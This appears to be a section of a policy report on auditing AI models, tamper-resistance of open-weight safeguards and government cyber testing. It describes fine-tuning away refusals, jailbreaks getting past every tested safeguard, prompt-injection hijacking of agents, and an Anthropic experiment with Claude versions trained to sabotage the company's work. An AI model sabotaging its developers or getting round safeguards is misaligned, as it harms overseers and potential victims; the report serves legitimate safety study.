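### Checking what a hosted service runs

An audit is useful only while people are using the model the auditor examined. This is easy to check with a downloaded file but harder with a hosted service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says that users of a closed model see the output of a hidden procedure, which may include one or more models and some processing before and after them.

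The same uncertainty affects open-weight models that someone else hosts. A host can save money by running a compressed copy or by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest host could recognise questions from a well-known test and use the genuine model only for those. Customers see only the text that comes back, so they can't readily tell whether the genuine model produced it.

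Results differ between hosting services, though not necessarily because of dishonesty. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which had gpt-oss-120b take the same mathematics competition 32 times on each of several services. The results varied surprisingly between services, even though all were supposed to be running the same model.

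Such variation makes substitution hard to detect, because a test strict enough to catch a cheat may also accuse an honest host with unusual settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that tries to allow for this using nothing but the returned text:

1. It works out how typical each answer is of the model that the host claims to run.
2. It adjusts for temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more or less varied.
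3. It counts the answers that still look out of place.
4. It compares that count with what a range of legitimate set-ups would produce.

The method's developers tested it on commercial services running two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and collected 143,955 responses. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from a different model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That is good enough for an auditor who can test repeatedly, but a single clean result would not be enough to rule out substitution by a host.

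To calculate how typical an answer is of the genuine model, however, the tester needs a copy of that model. Anyone can get a copy of an open-weight model, but only the developer has a closed one. Outsiders testing a closed model can at best save old answers and compare them with new ones, which might reveal that something had changed but not what.

Audits of closed models go out of date without anyone outside the company noticing. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without letting outside assessors re-examine them. They want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want those findings to expire automatically when the conditions change.

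### What a closed developer can show an auditor

Some of the most useful evidence about a model is not in its weights and has to come from the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists information an outside evaluator might want, including the make-up of the training data, an estimate of how much hazardous material got past the filters, transcripts of internal tests, and measurements of how well the safeguards work. It defines three levels of access. The lowest combines questions and answers with minimal information. The middle level adds some internal signals, fine-tuning and substantial information, and the highest gives full access to the model's internals and comprehensive records.

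Evaluators can also study published weights without a deadline, while their access to closed models may be short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious faults, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a longer window the developer may still be changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one evaluators saw.

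Developers worry, with some reason, that auditors will leak secrets. Even the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal something about its size and design. To limit the risk, an auditor can run tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises with an account that expires. Casper, Kolt and their co-authors used the term "de facto white-box" access for the most generous version of this, in which the auditor can run any test on the model but can't copy it. Such access would let the developer of a closed model offer an auditor nearly everything that publishing the weights would.

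An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much an insider's knowledge can help an audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, using records of how its staff used Claude. Two other versions were harmless. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on tasks unrelated to Anthropic. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. One of the researchers, who didn't know which model was which, reviewed the results and identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone had flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

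This was an easy case in one respect, because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage. But the team concluded that such models would be difficult to tell from harmless ones without data from the right setting. An outsider with the full weights might never have thought to test the model on Anthropic's own code.

Brundage and colleagues reviewed auditing as of December 2025 and found that most assessors had no more access than the public. Those with more had usually negotiated it in a confidential contract. Participation was voluntary, and assessors relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This provided some assurance, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word for it.

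Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop large frauds, as a warning against letting auditors earn most of their income from a few big clients. For AI, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend looking for ways to pay auditors that depend less on the company under audit. Auditors of open-weight models don't need the developer's consent, but somebody still has to pay for the hardware and expertise.

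People who test closed models without a contract are in an even weaker position. Someone probing a developer's safeguards in good faith can look much like an attacker, and the developer can suspend the account of either. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith research and auditing. Only people who follow established practice would be covered, so that the protection did not let anyone cause harm without liability. Testers who run their own copy of an open-weight model have no account to lose, but they have a harder time reporting what they find. A closed developer can appoint one person to deal with auditors, while a model with hundreds of derivatives has no equivalent contact.

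In the water-plant example, an auditor with the published weights could fine-tune the model to test how much it knows about industrial control systems. The auditor could publish the results without asking permission, and another laboratory could repeat the test on the identical file years later. But the auditor could not tell from the weights whether anyone had used the string in an attack, or whether the developer had known about it before release. An auditor inside a closed developer could search the logs for the string, trace the fault to a batch of training data and ask the engineers why they had missed it. That auditor would need to be granted access and allowed to publish the findings.

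Open-weight developers could also give auditors access to their training records and staff, which would leave auditors missing little except logs of private use, but few developers seem inclined to do so. Chae and colleagues found that model cards often omit even basic facts, such as which earlier model a release is based on and how its developer trained it to be safe.

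## Experiments on whether safeguards survive publication of the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't correct the copies other people have downloaded. Any safeguard must therefore be built into the weights before release and withstand attempts to remove it. Researchers test this by training a protected model further, as an attacker would, and recording how much training it takes before the safeguard fails.

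### What remains when the filters are gone

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train the model to refuse, surround it with filters and monitors, or control who may use it. Filters, monitors and access controls are not part of the model file, so the only safeguards in published weights are the refusal training and the missing knowledge.

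Refusal training is weak protection because it changes how a model responds to certain requests but leaves its knowledge largely intact. Fine-tuning can therefore undo it, sometimes by accident.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much the refusals were hiding. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing the safeguards. For each model they took two measurements: the share of multiple-choice questions it answered correctly on subjects related to weapons, and the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. They multiplied the two to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities":

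effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The "safety gap" is the difference in this figure between the model without its safeguards and the intact model. Suppose the intact model answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, which gives a score of 0.04. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score is 0.72 and the gap is 0.68.

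Most of the intact models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95%. Stripping hardly changed the models' accuracy. In biology, accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, so the gap between the scores of intact and stripped models also grew. A tester who looked only at the intact models would have missed this, because their scores stayed roughly flat as the larger models knew more but also refused more reliably.

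There is some reason to doubt the absolute numbers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the same biology questions right. Some of the rise with model size may therefore come from larger models guessing better. The formula also combines a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions with its accuracy on harmless ones, and the model may know less about the dangerous ones.

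### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer might try to make a model resist the fine-tuning that would otherwise easily remove its refusals. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. The team used TAR to protect both restrictions on dangerous knowledge and refusals of harmful requests, and reported that it was the first method to withstand the attacks they considered.

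The result depended heavily on the choice of attacks. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar method later in 2024. According to a summary by Dombrowski and colleagues, small differences in the attacker's training settings were enough to remove the protection. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR in their experiments, partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

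Such results come to be overstated because the people who invent a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on. An attack has many settings, and a real attacker needs only one combination that works, so a team that tries a few and fails to break its own model hasn't learned much. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers on new defences often report that the defences last for thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred.

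Hossain and colleagues tried to standardise the attack by subjecting 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than a tenth. They set this limit because a badly damaged model may agree to everything but be useless. When they ignored the limit, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

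The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. TAR lowered the worst score for an 8-billion-weight Llama model by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from failing to answer in the requested format.

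The team then applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack, and one cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore still help against accidental damage or an attacker who makes little effort. Preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights suggested that larger models are no harder to tamper with.

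Policy writing has been slow to reflect these results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, still presents TAR as promising, though it calls such methods early-stage and technically demanding.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker can undo a model's refusals but has to teach it anything it never learned. To find out how hard that is, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on different versions of the same data. They wanted to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

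The two-stage filter first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small AI model then selected which of the rest to drop. The strictest version skipped the model and dropped every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

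The filtered models showed no loss of general ability. On the harder of two biology tests, they did about as well as guessing. The team then fine-tuned them on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' biology knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's processing of a forbidden subject.

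Filtering failed when the prompt contained the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the matching abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. That is fair for a single fact in a single paper, but less reassuring if a model can combine hundreds of papers into a plan.

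Ten thousand steps is also a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think the real obstacle is finding good training data, because the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100. The two estimates are compatible because the lower one assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. Filtering may stop an amateur who lacks the data and skill, but it would hardly stop a government or a well-funded group.

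Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, ran their own experiments on protein language models, for which data is much less of an obstacle. These models learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually release them with open weights. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

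Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Predictions for other proteins improved equally in both cases. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and took less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public. The team tested performance on viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm, and trained each model only once.

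Filtering training data more precisely may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could have matched the largest filtered model's medical ability with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens as it did after a leading "unlearning" method.

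It was also easier to teach these models to refuse medical questions. This is surprising because one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar from unfamiliar material.

Both teams found that filtering removes more capability from larger models, but they disagree on whether it also becomes relatively harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This disagreement matters for regulation because the models that worry governments are hundreds of times larger than any in these experiments.

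### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Of these tests, only the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss in 2025 directly informed a decision to release a major model. The result was reassuring, but how far it can be trusted depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser and specialist data, some of it hard for a novice to assemble. For cyber skills, they used 264 hacking exercises.

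In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cyber training had very little effect. Without hints, the model failed every exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network, mostly for general reasons such as poor time management and giving up too soon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" risk level in either field.

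OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. However, a determined attacker might have got further than this test did, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the team did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the cyber scores were also too uncertain to distinguish the models reliably.

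The experiment also showed little benefit from partial filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. After both were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. Halving the data is much milder filtering than O'Brien and colleagues used, and a model can presumably learn a fact from the copies that remain. Developers who say they filtered their training data may therefore have achieved very different levels of protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned such filtering said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked that it worked.

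### A test for regulators, and where it fails

A regulator could require every developer of a highly capable open-weight model to attack it before release and report the results. Tse and colleagues call this a necessary step. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or the way they release it.

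To get comparable results, the regulator would have to fix in advance the attacker's budget and data, whether the attacker can supply documents, and how much general ability the model may lose. The budget is the hardest to choose. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and note that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The test should therefore assume the strongest team likely to publish such a version, even if most people who want to misuse the model have no technical skill.

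Even a well-designed test can show only that an attacker with the testers' resources could make the model dangerous, or that the particular methods they tried did not work. Tse and colleagues want developers to report a wider margin of uncertainty for open-weight models than for models behind an API, but none of these experiments shows how wide it should be. TAR's history suggests that a regulator should at least have someone other than the developer run the attack.

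The available protections also work much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as producing abusive text. The specific facts a model needs to help with a weapon come from a small part of its training data, whereas it can learn rudeness from almost any part.

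Cyber skills are probably the hardest case. The knowledge that helps someone break into a system largely overlaps with what a programmer needs to secure it, and Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate the two as an open question. The developer in the water-plant example could filter out documents about industrial control systems, which might help a little, but an attacker could supply the missing manuals. Filtering out programming and network security would ruin the product. The developer could still use a worst-case test to find out whether the model was too dangerous to publish, but the test would not provide a way to make it safe.

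### Weaknesses of closed models

The safeguards on closed models also fail. Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways of wording requests that take little effort and get past even the filters developers place around their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published weights can make this easier because attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

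Hosted fine-tuning exposes a closed model to some of the same tampering as an open one. Providers check the examples that customers submit, but Hossain and colleagues report that customers can disguise harmful training well enough to pass these checks. The provider can still restrict how the training changes the model, repair the customised version afterwards, or withdraw it, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy.

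Filtering also works better for a closed model, because the developer controls what information the model can access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a separate database that the model can use only for trusted customers' requests. The model could then give a vaccine researcher full answers but would have almost no knowledge of the subject when answering a stranger.

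## What government testers can do and what they have found

OpenAI was judging its own product when it ran its worst-case test of gpt-oss. A government could run the same kind of test without a financial interest in the result. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test models and publish their findings, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers under the EU's AI Act. Their results are evidence about the models and also indicate how much a government can find out, how quickly, and with whose permission.

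### Staff and money

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. A spending plan by its parent ministry, DSIT (2025), allots it slightly less, £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, to "maintain current operations". Because that sum is flat, it will buy a little less each year as prices rise.

CAISI is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. Gates and Szakal are officials at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The extra money would pay for testing commercial models, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing the leading Chinese models. It would also go towards "global adoption of American AI", so the office that compares American and Chinese models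 has an interest in how the comparison turns out. AISI tests some of the same models, which provides some check on CAISI's results.

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply to the European Parliament by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forkast put the total at about 165 after enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. Many of the staff work on areas other than general-purpose models, such as robotics, health and innovation policy. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Hiring has been slow. When the Office had about 125 staff, Transformer's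 *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That is nearly ten times CAISI's budget and somewhat more than AISI's. Investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. The leading American developers are much larger.

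Testers don't need to match these sums, because testing a model costs far less than training one. But they need some of the same people that AI companies hire. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI had a harder time. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after a former Anthropic employee had reportedly held the job for only four days.

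### Testing with and without the developer's consent

A government needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release. AISI also has early access to leading models for testing, and some developers give it privileged information about how they build their models.

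Developers that cooperate can give testers early access to a model and also switch off the filters around it. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their filters switched off, so that the filters would not hide what the models could do. SaferAI, a non-profit that also evaluated GLM-5.2, evidently had no such version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The model refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Good safeguards against attackers can therefore also prevent independent testers from measuring what a closed model can do, unless the developer gives them special access.

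A government can test an open-weight model without negotiating access with its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup.

The drawback is that CAISI's findings came too late to affect the decision to release GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). That is quick for a small office, but by then anyone who wanted to use the model for an attack had had access to it for a month.

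Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came closer to giving testers both advantages. Moonshot opened a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. But Moonshot's hosting setup limited the two institutes to some of their tests, and CAISI had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. If the results had been alarming, Moonshot would have had little time to reconsider releasing the weights.

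### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. It tested each open-weight model, looked for a leading closed model that had done about equally well, and counted the months between their release dates. The estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI picked because each might have been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out.

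One part of the study consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

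The other part used a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to break into. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model in cyber skills even when it was new.

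AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which trailed by more than seven months on the simulated attack.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could run the simulated attack about 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one run with Opus, and so may accept the weaker model, at least for jobs where a failed attempt has no consequences.

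AISI lists several limits to its results, which apply only to cyber skills. It made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

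Other estimates fall in or near the same range. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, as AISI had found on the short tasks, and matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability during the first part of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI, measured a longer gap in cyber skills alone for the later GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held".

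| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 32-step attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined cyber index | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
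| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, newer simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to the hosted service, 5 to the weights |

A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability on a given day. Being five months behind matters little when closed models are improving slowly, but a great deal when they have just made a leap. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest leaps AISI had ever seen.

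In its evaluation that July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

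Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing firm Irregular, also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, although it solved nothing in the firm's hardest set.

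The Decoder offers an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking compared with its general ability. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, filters on a closed model also slow down its imitators. But the explanation is a guess based on an accusation, and Moonshot's next model did not have the same weakness.

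### What the testers found about safeguards

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals as well as its skill. The model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks without stating a criminal purpose, so an attacker could get its help just by leaving out the motive.

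In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. It did better against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to take over an AI agent that reads it. None of the publicly available attacks worked, but GLM-5.2 was less resistant than the American models to attacks that CAISI designed specifically for it.

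SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused no requests in its cyber or biology tests. This doesn't contradict CAISI's findings, since whether the model refuses depends so much on how a request is worded. The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, and CAISI found no safety test results from Z.ai.

CAISI says none of these tests used a version of the model with its refusals removed, and it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The omission probably makes little difference for hacking, because GLM-5.2 already helped with everything that lacked an openly malicious purpose. It matters more for biology, where the model refused some questions. To measure the worst case, a government would have to train a dangerous version itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

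Closed models' safeguards also fail under government testing. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers its first two years of work. But some safeguards are getting much harder to beat. For certain kinds of request, getting past one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as it did for another model released six months earlier. When AISI finds a weakness in a closed model, it can tell the developer, who can fix it, whereas a report on an open-weight model mainly serves to warn potential victims and advise whoever trains the next one.

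Moonshot says it measured the ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to write working attacks and deliberately weakened that ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Nobody outside Moonshot could check this at that stage.

AISI's results came out on 8 December, after the weights had been made public. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. Martin (2026) reports the figures in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a simulated small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all, and neither completed the hardest test. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused nothing, and AISI did not have to trick or modify it.

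Each model had only ten attempts, so a difference of one success could easily be luck and doesn't show that Kimi is better. The results do make it unlikely that Moonshot's changes left the model harmless. Moonshot may well still have weakened the particular skill it measured, because breaking into a network also relies on other things, such as stolen passwords and badly configured machines. To check Moonshot's claim before the release, a government would have needed access to the model both before and after the change.

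### Preparation time

AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders. The idea works as follows:

1. A closed model acquires a dangerous skill, and government testers measure it.
2. They warn the organisations at risk, some of which can use the closed model to find their own weak points.
3. Those organisations repair what they can.
4. Some months later an open-weight model reaches the same level, and anyone can use the skill without safeguards.

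This gives governments a reason to test closed models even if they worry mainly about open ones. In early December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and AISI did not plant a route through it. Martin cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the abilities of today's best closed models will probably be available in open-weight models in 2027, which gives hospitals and power companies a rough date by which they should be ready.

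The date is a forecast, and the past gap is only a guide to it. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that closed models had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched that leap by the autumn. The scheme would fail altogether if an open-weight developer reached a dangerous skill first, or if a closed developer did and withheld its model from government testers.

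Defenders also don't have exclusive access to the new abilities during these months. Anthropic promised them a head start when it limited access to Mythos Preview in April, but within weeks AISI found GPT-5.5 nearly as good. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Defenders' safety then depended partly on how well two companies' safeguards kept attackers from misusing the models, and AISI has found a way past every safeguard it has tested.

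It is also uncertain whether defenders can use the time. By early November, software maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Once a fix is released, the organisations that use the software still have to install it. Four to seven months is enough to patch a well-run company's servers, but probably not to replace old equipment in a water plant.

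An open-weight developer can give others some time to prepare by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in its staged release of GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That might be enough time for the security partners who tested the model early to fix a few urgent problems in their own products. But CAISI took just over three weeks to assess the previous model, so two weeks was too short for a comparable government assessment, let alone for anyone to act on the results.

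### Keeping up with releases

AISI examined more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, most of them closed, or a little over one a month. The 37 families of open-weight models that Paskov and colleagues reviewed came out at a rate of more than two a month, not counting derivatives. AISI and CAISI could not examine all of these families in depth and do not try to.

Government testers concentrate on the models most likely to be the strongest. This makes sense for general-purpose models, because if the best open-weight model can't carry out an attack, a weaker one probably can't either. It works less well for specialised models, such as those trained on protein sequences, which may be dangerous in one field while doing badly on every general test. It can also miss a modified version that someone has trained to hack better than the original.

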